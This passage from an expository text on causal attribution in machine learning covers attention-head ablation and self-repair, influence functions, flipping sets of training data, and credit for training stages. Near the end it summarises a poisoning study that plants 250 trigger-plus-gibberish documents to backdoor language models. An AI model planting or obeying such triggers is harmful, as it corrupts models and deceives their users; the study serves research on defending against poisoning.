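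The verdict depends on the threshold used to define the outcome. If the outcome were "the margin is at least 2.4", the name movers would be a but-for cause. If it were "GPT-2 prefers Mary to John", holding these eight backups fixed would not be enough to change it, because a margin of 1.72 is still above zero. The size of the effect is more informative than the yes-or-no verdict.

The experimenter also has to know which heads to hold. If none are held, the backups compensate, but if every other head is held, the test misses the heads that detect the repeated name, because they work through the name movers. AC2 requires only that some suitable set exists, but the 141 heads other than the name movers have about 3 × 10⁴² subsets. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the 2015 definition more manageable by limiting the test to explicit pools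 of candidate causes and of variables to hold. Someone still has to choose those pools. Wang and colleagues found the backups only because they already knew which heads to ablate first, so the remedy depends on understanding much of the mechanism in advance.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a general problem for interpretability research, which tries to explain networks through their internal parts. Most causal methods in the field change one component at a time and keep those that affect the output. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Removing only one changes little, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. This is overdetermination, and Mueller expects it to be common because developers can often remove large parts of a network without much loss.

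He classes GPT-2's backup heads as preemption instead. In his account, ablating one component at a time reveals the main component but not the backup, which shows up only after the main one is removed. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, as in GPT-2. If it compensated fully, ablating either component alone would not change the output, and the test would miss both.

Another problem is that each event in a chain may depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. Mueller uses an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. On Lewis's account, a chain of dependence is enough for causation, so the boulder caused the survival. The HP definition avoids this conclusion, because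 without the boulder the hiker lives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

Researchers often draw a network's mechanism as a diagram of arrows from component to component. Even when the arrows run from one component through a second to the output, the first may have no effect on the output. We can safely infer an effect if the first component can put the second into any of its states and every route to the output passes through the second. Mueller thinks individual neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because information can take so many routes around them.

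Keeping only components that affect the output also has a drawback, because the diagram can omit what leads into a component it includes. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. Their diagram included a component for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the method with that component as the target and found components earlier in the network that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. But including every such local link would make the diagram too large to read.

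Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by removing them when they are active and by inserting their activity when they are not. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which Mueller co-wrote, shows how much this can matter. Replacing one name mover's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names lowered the margin by 0.294. Inserting the head's normal output while the network ran on the three-name sentence raised the margin by 2.575. The head ranks twelfth of 144 on the removal test and first on the insertion test.

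The insertion test also underrates some heads. It gives almost no credit to those that help detect a repeated name, because the three-name sentence has no repeated name. Eight of these nine heads fall outside the top 26. Using both tests is better than using either alone, but some relationships appear only when researchers ablate heads in groups. For example, one backup head lowers the margin in favor of "John" by 0.36 in the intact network, but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated.

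### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late components that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

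Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any of them. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would reward robustness.

They also ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that worked in the intact network or to the parts that compensate for its loss, and suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to answer this. The HP definition favors the original layer, because the extra contribution from the other parts never happened in the intact run and so fails AC1.

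Self-repair does not always grow with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested the name task on six Pythia models. They compared ablations that removed the same direct contribution to the margin, 0.5:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss in the final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.5 | none (a gain of about 0.05) |
| 12 billion | 0.5 | about 0.38 |

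A but-for test would miss these heads completely in the smallest model but capture about three quarters of their contribution in the largest. This matters for compressing networks, because compression damages some components, and a method that seems harmless on a small model may hurt the performance of a large one. But the result comes from one task, and McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation at 7 billion parameters on another, so it doesn't show that larger models have little redundancy in general.

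### Backups or counterweights?

Much of the compensation in the smallest Pythia model came from heads that normally lower the right name's score. When the name movers weaken, these heads lower it less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. On their view, ablation reduces suppression that was already there and doesn't activate a dormant backup.

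They tested this by weakening a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on only after a failure should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion when the models classified statements as true or false, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. The strongest counterweight by far was one of the two heads that normally lower the margin.

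This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although a slightly curved line fits the large models' responses better than a straight one. It is weaker evidence for a single explanation of self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their visible links to words about truth and falsity.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation, and the correction grows with the previous layer's contribution. But GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this correction cannot explain the original backup heads.

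If Ahmad and colleagues are right, "preemption" is a somewhat misleading name for self-repair, because a counterweight is already acting on the output, whereas Billy's rock does nothing to the bottle in the actual story. The same remedy works for both, since holding a component at its actual value stops a backup from starting and a counterweight from weakening.

### Searching for sets, and the case for present methods

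Gong and colleagues find backups with less computation than trying every set would take. They measure each head's effect with the name movers working and again with them ablated, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per head, plus two shared runs. A known backup outranked another head in 94% of comparisons, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. They also prove that measurements of individual components in an intact network cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

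The method still needs someone to supply the main components. When Gong and colleagues started from three wrong heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. In eight other models, the heads the method selected always beat random ones, but they beat the next-best heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

The 26-head account of GPT-2's mechanism is incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the 26-head mechanism and the whole network differently. Tests with random sets suggested that the account was nearly complete, but a search that built up sets one head at a time found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

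Some researchers nevertheless think present methods are good enough, at least when used carefully. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually partial, so ablation still detects some effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that a component may have a role even if ablating it has no effect, but argues that practical strategies can deal with this problem and that it is not an obstacle in principle. Mueller also wants to keep counterfactual methods, because networks are far easier to intervene on than most things researchers study. He concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so ablating one component at a time can find each of them.

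He is less willing to accept missing a few components in exchange for a faster search. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing the more redundant kinds. He also does not think it is enough to reply that effects in networks come in degrees, because researchers usually set a cut-off and discard whatever falls below it.

These replies are strongest when the aim is to find some important components and weakest when it is to rule a component out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the mechanisms researchers identify typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behavior. How far to trust a single ablation also depends on the comparison input. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed one word from singular to plural, the removal and insertion tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically,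 with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 on the name task in the larger GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names for comparison.

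## Removing examples from the training data: which data caused a prediction

Ablating a component can show how a trained network reaches an answer, but not why training produced that component. To find out, researchers can change the training data, train the network again and compare the results. Removing one example at a time can miss redundant causes, just as ablating one attention head at a time can.

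### A training run as a causal model

The causal model of a training run uses the update rule as its equations. Besides the starting parameters and the order of the data, its context includes the random seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes. The endogenous variables are the batches and the parameters after each step. For a single example to count as a cause, it also needs a variable of its own. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example zᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1. For plain gradient descent, their equation is

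θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ Σ wᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θₖ)

where the sum covers the examples in the batch at step k, and ∇L(zᵢ, θₖ) is the gradient of the loss on zᵢ. Setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i and leaves all the other examples in their places.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the model trains on the numbers 8, 4 and 0, one at a time. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so its gradient is θ − z. With a learning rate of ½, each step moves θ halfway to the number it is training on.

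| Parameter | As it happened | 8 removed | 0 removed | 8 and 0 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After the 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After the 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the 8 lowers the final parameter by 1, and removing the 0 raises it by 2. Removing both leaves it at 2, although the separate effects add up to a rise of 1. Without the 8, the parameter is only 2 when training reaches the 0, so the 0 lowers it by 1 instead of 2. Removing the 4 has no effect, because the parameter was already 4 when training reached it.

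The HP definition also allows the test to freeze parameters at their actual values. If each example appears only once, freezing all the parameters after the training step that uses it erases the example's effect. Freezing could matter if the causal model had separate variables for parts of the network, as it did with GPT-2's backup heads.

In ordinary training, the batches depend only on the context. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyzes systems that influence the data they later learn from. In these systems, removing an early example can change which examples arrive later, so the causal model must also include equations for the batches.

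### Seven positive examples and four negative

The simplest case of redundant data involves a model that always predicts the more common label in its training set, with ties counting as positive. It trains on 7 positive and 4 negative examples, so it predicts "positive".

| Positive examples removed | Positive left | Negative left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | positive |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | positive |
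| 3 | 4 | 4 | positive (tie) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | negative |

No single removal changes the prediction, so no example is a but-for cause. Removing any four positive examples changes it, and four is the minimum. Under the 2015 HP definition, each of the 35 sets of four is therefore a cause, and every positive example is part of 20 of them. A positive example becomes decisive only after three others are removed, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4. The negative examples have responsibility 0, because removing them only strengthens the majority.

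This is the same problem as the 11-0 election, with training examples in place of voters. In the election, we can tell immediately from the vote count how many votes must change, but a real model would have to be retrained for each set of examples tested. A set of 6,920 movie reviews has about 7 × 10³¹ subsets of size ten.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Even testing single examples takes a lot of computation. Leave-one-out retraining trains the model once on all the data and once more without the example being tested, so testing all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, popularized a shortcut from statistics that needs only the run on all the data.

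Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ̂) = 0. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example z. The new minimum θ_ε satisfies

∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

If ε is small, θ_ε is close to θ̂, and we can replace the gradients with a straight-line approximation around θ̂:

∇J(θ̂) + H(θ_ε − θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

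Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In the average, each example has weight 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the predicted change in that loss:

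change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive number means that the example was helping, since the model would do worse without it.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single minimum where H is invertible, that training reached that minimum, and that removing one example is a small change. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Koh and Liang trained one to recognize handwritten digits, then removed the 500 examples with the largest predicted effects one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

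The majority-label model fits this form if we write 1 for positive and 0 for negative and use the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is then the share of positive examples, 7/11 or about 0.636, and the model predicts "positive" if θ is at least 0.5. H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing a positive example changes θ by (0.636 − 1)/11, or about −0.033. The true change is about −0.036, because 6 of the remaining 10 examples are positive.

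So a redundant example can have a measurable influence even though removing it would not flip the prediction, provided we measure something graded, such as a share or a probability. Adding the estimates to work out the effect of removing several examples is less reliable. For four removals, the estimates add up to a drop of 0.132, which would leave θ at 0.504 and the prediction unchanged. But θ actually falls to 3/7, or 0.429, which flips the prediction. If we relied on the formula, we would remove five examples when four are enough, because it does not account for each removal making the remaining examples count for more.

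### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, use influence functions to search for small sets of this kind. Their simpler algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for one test case.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those that most support the current prediction.
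3. Add up the estimated changes in that order until the total would carry the probability across the threshold. The examples counted so far form the set.

A second algorithm tries to shrink that set. It updates the parameters as if the set had been removed, recalculates the influences, and looks for a smaller set within the first. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average.

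Yang and colleagues tested both on five collections of texts, using logistic regression. Its inputs were either word counts or features from BERT, a language model released in 2018. The table gives results for the second algorithm, with word counts before the slash and BERT features after it:

| Texts | Training examples | Average set size | Set found | Prediction flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
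| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 151 / 303 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 134 / 135 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 345 / 327 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 / 239 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 177 / 569 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% |

The last two columns are percentages of all test cases. When the algorithm found a set, removing it usually flipped the prediction, but for tweets with BERT features about a quarter of the sets failed to do so. The simpler algorithm's sets for those tweets were larger (858 examples on average) and failed somewhat less often. Shrinking a set leaves less margin for errors in the estimates.

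If a set of k training examples is the smallest whose removal flips a prediction, each member has responsibility 1/k, so a movie review in a smallest set of 151 would have responsibility 1/151. But the algorithms don't prove that a set is the smallest. If removing a set of 151 flips the prediction on retraining, the set contains a smallest subset whose removal also flips it. That subset has at most 151 members, so each of them has responsibility of at least 1/151. Other members of the full set may have contributed nothing. If the prediction doesn't flip, we learn nothing about responsibility from the set.

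In some cases, removing a single training example was enough to change the prediction. A student's essay about a brave cyclist deserved an A, but the model did not give it one. The algorithm found that removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the result. That makes the memoir essay a but-for cause with responsibility 1. The student could reasonably object that an essay on an unrelated subject should not have decided the grade.

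Yang and colleagues propose using the sets for this kind of challenge. A refused loan applicant could ask for the training records behind the refusal and argue that some of them were wrong. But a prediction can have several flipping sets, just as the majority-label model has 35. A lender who showed the applicant only one could choose the set whose records were easiest to defend.

### Changing labels instead

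A modeler can also intervene on an example by changing its label. In the majority-label model, changing two positive labels to negative leaves 5 positive and 6 negative examples, so two label changes reverse the majority, which would take four removals. Each positive example's responsibility therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if the modeler allows labels to change, even though the training run is the same. As with the poisoners' doses, the answer depends on which alternatives the model includes.

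The effect can be much larger with real data. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared the average sizes of the sets that each kind of change required:

| Data | Examples to remove | Examples to relabel |
|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 440 | 67 |
| Movie reviews | 637 | 139 |
| Hate speech | 412 | 49 |

For a hate-speech prediction with sets of these sizes, an example's responsibility would be about 1/412 for removal and 1/49 for relabeling. (The averages come from a random subset of test cases, and the removal figure for movie reviews is far higher than in the earlier study, so the sizes evidently depend a lot on which predictions one looks at.)

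The algorithm looks for a set of training examples to relabel so that a prediction flips. It found no set for 39% of the loan cases. Retraining with the new labels flipped the prediction for only 51 to 87% of the sets it did find, depending on the data and features. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that relabeling less than 2% of the data can "always" flip a prediction.

Flipping sets can still help locate bad data. In one test, the researchers gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely marked 90% of the creditworthy X applicants as defaulters. When the resulting model wrongly classified an X applicant, an average of 60% of the flipping set came from the falsified records, compared with 23% for Y applicants. Such a difference is useful evidence for someone who suspects a lender's records are biased against a group, though the researchers already knew which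 records were false.

### Why the estimates miss in neural networks

The loss of a neural network usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes small movements from the trained ones.
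- Researchers add a damping term to make H invertible, which favors solutions close to the trained parameters.
- The trained parameters are not at a minimum, so some of the change on retraining comes from training for longer.
- The straight-line approximation is inexact.
- So is the calculation of H⁻¹, since H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters.

The first three caused most of the mismatch on every task Bae and colleagues tried. They conclude that influence functions instead give a fairly accurate estimate of how the network would change if we removed an example's contribution while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to what they are now. They argue that this estimate is often good enough for finding mislabeled data. But it is not enough to decide whether an example was a cause in the HP sense, because that depends on what the training run would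 have produced without the example.

This matters for the largest applications of influence functions, which include a language model with 52 billion parameters (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that, for networks that have not converged, the estimates approximate Bae and colleagues' quantity rather than the effect of retraining.

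Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates against retrained models. They removed every sentence with a given property from the training data of GPT-2-type models, then retrained them. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers then tested whether influence functions traced the abilities the retrained models had lost to the missing sentences.

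A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text. Researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and those that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts it had learned, or about 40%. It may have inferred some of the rest from related facts or guessed them from which answers were common. The surviving facts had redundant support in the data that a search for sentences stating them would not have revealed.

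For the facts that were lost, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. Most mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. The methods did much better on sentences like "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten had the same grammatical pattern. For reflexives like "himself", they scored 30%, while BM25, a standard word-matching search, scored 100%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that benchmarks give conflicting results on whether BM25 or gradient-based methods work better.

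A low score here does not necessarily indicate an error, because a sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped the model learn about France's capital. The researchers would have had to remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain the model to find out.

### The same data with another seed

Training twice on the same data with different seeds generally gives two different models. In the three-number example, reversing the order to 0, 4, 8 changes the final parameter from 2 to 5. Removing the 8 now lowers it by 3 instead of 1, because the 8 comes last and no later step reduces its effect. In real networks, later examples don't always have more influence. *f-INE* (2025) describes an example whose influence score was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Scores from three common methods all varied widely with the order of the data.

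Averaging over many seeds reduces this noise but multiplies the number of training runs. To measure the effects of just 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small 51 times for each of 50 seeds, once on all the data and once with each example left out. That took 2,550 runs on a training set of only 1,024 short sequences.

Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to fix the seed. They point out that if seeds vary, training randomness causes part of the error in any prediction, and no method based on the data can remove that part. With the seed, starting parameters and data order fixed, the same data always produces the same model, so one can ask how that particular model would have behaved if an example had been left out of its training data.

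Fixing the seed matches the HP definition, which judges causes in one context. But we can get a correct answer for a fixed seed and still learn little about the example. If training is so sensitive that almost any small change would flip a prediction, removing a harmless example might flip it too. The example would then be a but-for cause by luck, just as guessing heads can be a but-for cause of losing $10,000 on a coin toss. Someone deciding which data to buy for the next model should average over seeds, because nobody knows yet which seed's effects will matter.

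Pearl's probability of necessity combines the two approaches. It is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the event, given that both did happen. Suppose developers train a model with 100 seeds, with and without an example z, and record whether it approves a certain loan:

| | Approves without z | Refuses without z |
|---|---|---|
| Approves with z | 56 | 24 |
| Refuses with z | 4 | 16 |

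With z in the data, the model approves the loan for 80 seeds, and removing z would reverse 24 of those approvals. If the deployed model approved the loan but its seed is unknown, the probability of necessity is 24/80 = 0.3. The average approval rates alone, 80% with z and 60% without it, are compatible with any probability of necessity from 0.25 to 0.5. If the seed is known, no average over seeds is needed, because removing z either reverses that model's approval or doesn't.

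The table requires paired runs that share a seed and a data order. Deleting z can shift every later example forward by one place, in which case some of the 24 reversals may have nothing to do with what z contained. Developers can avoid this problem by setting z's weight to 0 instead of deleting it.

Even an average over training runs can hide an example's effect, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of outcomes. In a small regression problem, they found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. Removing such a point could turn approvals into refusals in some runs and refusals into approvals in others, so the approval rate might hardly change.

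### Differentiating through the whole run

The most accurate methods of 2025 and 2026 calculate influence from the steps that training took, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backward through these steps from the final prediction. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each example's weight at that step would have affected the final prediction. Adding up the steps gives each example's influence, which is the exact effect of a *tiny* change in its weight. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, MAGIC adds their influences.

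Researchers usually check such predictions by removing many random subsets of the data, retraining on what remains, and calculating how well the predicted order of the results matches the actual order. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the image test with ten seeds and proposed SPELL, a method that uses fewer computing resources.

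| Model | Share removed | Exact influence | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 (older methods) |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 | about 0 (older methods) |
| ResNet-9, ten seeds | 1% | 0.91 | 0.34 (SPELL) |
| ResNet-9, ten seeds | 5% | 0.78 | 0.27 (SPELL) |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning | 5% | above 0.99 | 0.39 (SPELL) |

The largest model in these tests, Gemma-2B, has about 2 billion parameters, and the researchers traced its behavior only to the fine-tuning data. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights have proportionate effects, and developers sometimes have to modify the training procedure to achieve this. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the starting point, but then examples used in those steps cannot count as causes.

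Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is reasonable for a single disputed decision by a small model, but explaining 500 predictions takes 500 backward passes. SPELL needs fewer passes because each one can measure a weighted mixture of predictions. Its scores in the table come from 50 passes for 500 predictions. With 100 passes, its scores for removing 1% rise to 0.45 on images and 0.55 on the language model, still far below the exact method's.

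Random removals are also a fairly easy test. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing a random 1% takes out about ten of them, and the model can still reproduce the fact. Someone looking for the cause would want to remove all thousand. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes this criticism of methods that add up the effects of single examples. In the paper's example, an artist suspects that a model's output derives from their work, and the relevant question is how likely that output would have been without any of the artist's pictures.

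Gunn's method also estimates how removals interact. In the three-number example, removing the 8 alone had an effect of −1, and removing the 0 alone had an effect of +2. Their interaction is −1, so the estimated effect of removing both is 0, which is correct. With thousands of examples there are far too many interactions to store, so Gunn's program measures random combinations of them during training. He proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small, with each halving of the error taking roughly four times the computation.

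The proof assumes that interactions among larger groups of examples shrink quickly. Gunn found that this held in a few experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. The assumption may be least likely to hold where redundancy is greatest, since a model might still learn a fact repeated in a thousand documents unless nearly all of them were removed.

### Planting documents

Researchers can also test the effect of a group of examples by adding it to the training data themselves, so they don't have to find it there. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the pretraining data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to test whether a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever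 it saw the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, using three seeds for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of planted documents.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to produce the behavior, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

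## Skipping a stage of training: which part of development is accountable

Suppose again that a model has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to a target at each training step. This time the target is 1 at the first step and 2 at the second, so the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 1.25. We can find out what each step contributed by skipping only that step and carrying out the rest of the training as before.

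| Steps skipped | After step 1 | After step 2 | Effect of the skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.25 | |
| Step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

As with removing training examples, the effects of skipping each step alone don't add up to the effect of skipping both. The separate effects sum to 1, but skipping both steps changes the result by 1.25, because step 2 halves whatever step 1 added unless we skip step 2 as well.

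In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues ask how the finished model would behave if a whole stage's updates had not occurred. They write γ(x, θ) for how well a model with parameters θ does on a test case x. In their experiments, this is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The effect of a stage S is

τ = γ(x, final parameters) − γ(x, final parameters without S)

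so a positive number means that the stage helped. This is the but-for test with a graded outcome.

### Following a skipped step to the end

Retraining without the stage gives τ directly. To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a record of the run that took place. They imagine a second run that skips one step, t, and follow the gap between the two. In its plainest form, the calculation goes as follows:

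1. Right after step t, the runs differ by exactly the update that one of them skipped, so the gap is w = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ.
2. At each later step k, both runs use the same batch but compute its gradient at different parameters. If the gap is small, the two gradients differ by about Hₖw, where Hₖ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on that batch. After the step, the gap is therefore about w − ηₖHₖw, or (I − ηₖHₖ)w, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by one such matrix per step gives the gap at the end of training.
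3. The final gap times the gradient of γ gives the estimated effect of step t on the test case.
4. The estimate for a stage is the sum of the estimates for its steps.

Many training programs also carry part of each update over into the next one (momentum) and pull the parameters slightly toward zero (weight decay). The full method includes both, so it tracks a gap in the momentum as well as in the parameters. The final gap doesn't depend on the test case, so one calculation can be used for any number of predictions.

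In the one-parameter example, the loss is ½(θ − z)² for a target z, the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is ½. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by ½. The method gives 0.25 for step 1 and 0.75 for step 2, both exact. For the two steps together it gives 1 instead of 1.25, because it still halves step 1's contribution at step 2, even though the imagined run skips step 2.

A small adjustment would fix this. For a stage of consecutive steps, we can take the net change in the parameters over the stage and pass it through only the later steps. In the example there are no later steps, so the estimate is 1.25.

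### Why early stages are hardest

The calculation assumes that the gap stays small. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error when it doesn't:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛ(K − s))

Here K is the number of steps in the run, s is the stage's first step, D is the combined size of the stage's updates and η is the highest learning rate. Λ limits how fast training can widen a gap between two runs. L reflects how much the curvature of the loss can vary and how sharply γ responds to the parameters, and it grows with the number of steps remaining. If 2ηΛ is 0.01, the exponential factor is about 2.7 for a stage that begins 100 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that begins 1,000 steps before it. Pretraining does badly because it comes first and its updates are large.

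The proof covers the corrected calculation, not the sum that Zhang and colleagues present as their estimator. In the one-parameter example the curvature is constant, so if γ is the parameter, L is 0 and the bound allows no error, but the sum is off by 0.25. The bound is a useful guide to what makes an estimate unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the published scores.

It may also be too pessimistic about how fast gaps grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network during training, changed one copy slightly and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the very start of training made the finished networks differ substantially, but the same change had much less effect even 0.5% of the way through. This supports the view that early stages are the hardest to trace, although the gaps did not grow exponentially. Late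 stages can also be hard to trace, because some language models became more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning after longer pretraining.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of changing a single training text, using 32 training runs of a small GPT-2 model. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in a batch. The distance between the altered model and its unaltered twin was 1.4 after fifty steps, 220 about halfway through training and 237 at the end, while two models with different seeds ended up 533 apart. The distance was about the same whether the inserted passage was fluent English or random characters. Fifty steps after seeing the passage, the altered models predicted it measurably better than their twins did for all eight seeds, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference.

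A change early in training can alter a model a lot while leaving little trace of what the change was. If the same is true of whole stages, better estimators would only partly help, because even the exact effect of skipping an early stage could be partly due to chance, as the effect of skipping a single example can be.

### Checking the scores against retraining

Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of actually skipping stages. They began with small networks trained to recognize handwritten MNIST digits. In one test, the training data had no 4s except for a single image at step 30. The method correctly gave that step the largest positive effect on recognizing 4s, and a slightly negative effect on recognizing a 9, which looks similar. In another, five batches in a row had wrong labels, and the method gave those steps negative scores. A third test used upright digits,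 then digits turned by 45 degrees, then by 90, and each stage helped most with digits at its own angle.

Across these tests, the estimated and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.9456. DVEmb, an earlier method for single examples whose estimates they added up over each stage, reached 0.9417, so the new method had almost no advantage. It did better on harder tasks with three stages each. The table gives the correlations for stages 1, 2 and 3 in order:

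| Task | What changed between stages | Zhang and colleagues | DVEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | a new set of 1,000 faces | 0.55, 0.70, 0.84 | 0.44, 0.63, 0.42 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | the group mentioned: Christian, black, male | 0.86, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.78, 0.96, 0.85 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | the country: US, Spain, Vietnam | 0.93, 0.98, 0.74 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.70 |

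The toxicity model was a fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemma 3, and the others were image networks. The bound suggests that, other things being equal, the last stage should be the easiest to estimate, but for X-rays it was the hardest.

These correlations don't test whether the estimated effects are the right size. Each one compares the estimated and actual effects of a single stage across many test cases, so it shows whether the method identifies the cases the stage helped most. The correlation would be the same if every estimate for that stage were ten times too large. Someone assigning blame needs estimates of the right size, because they have to compare one stage with another.

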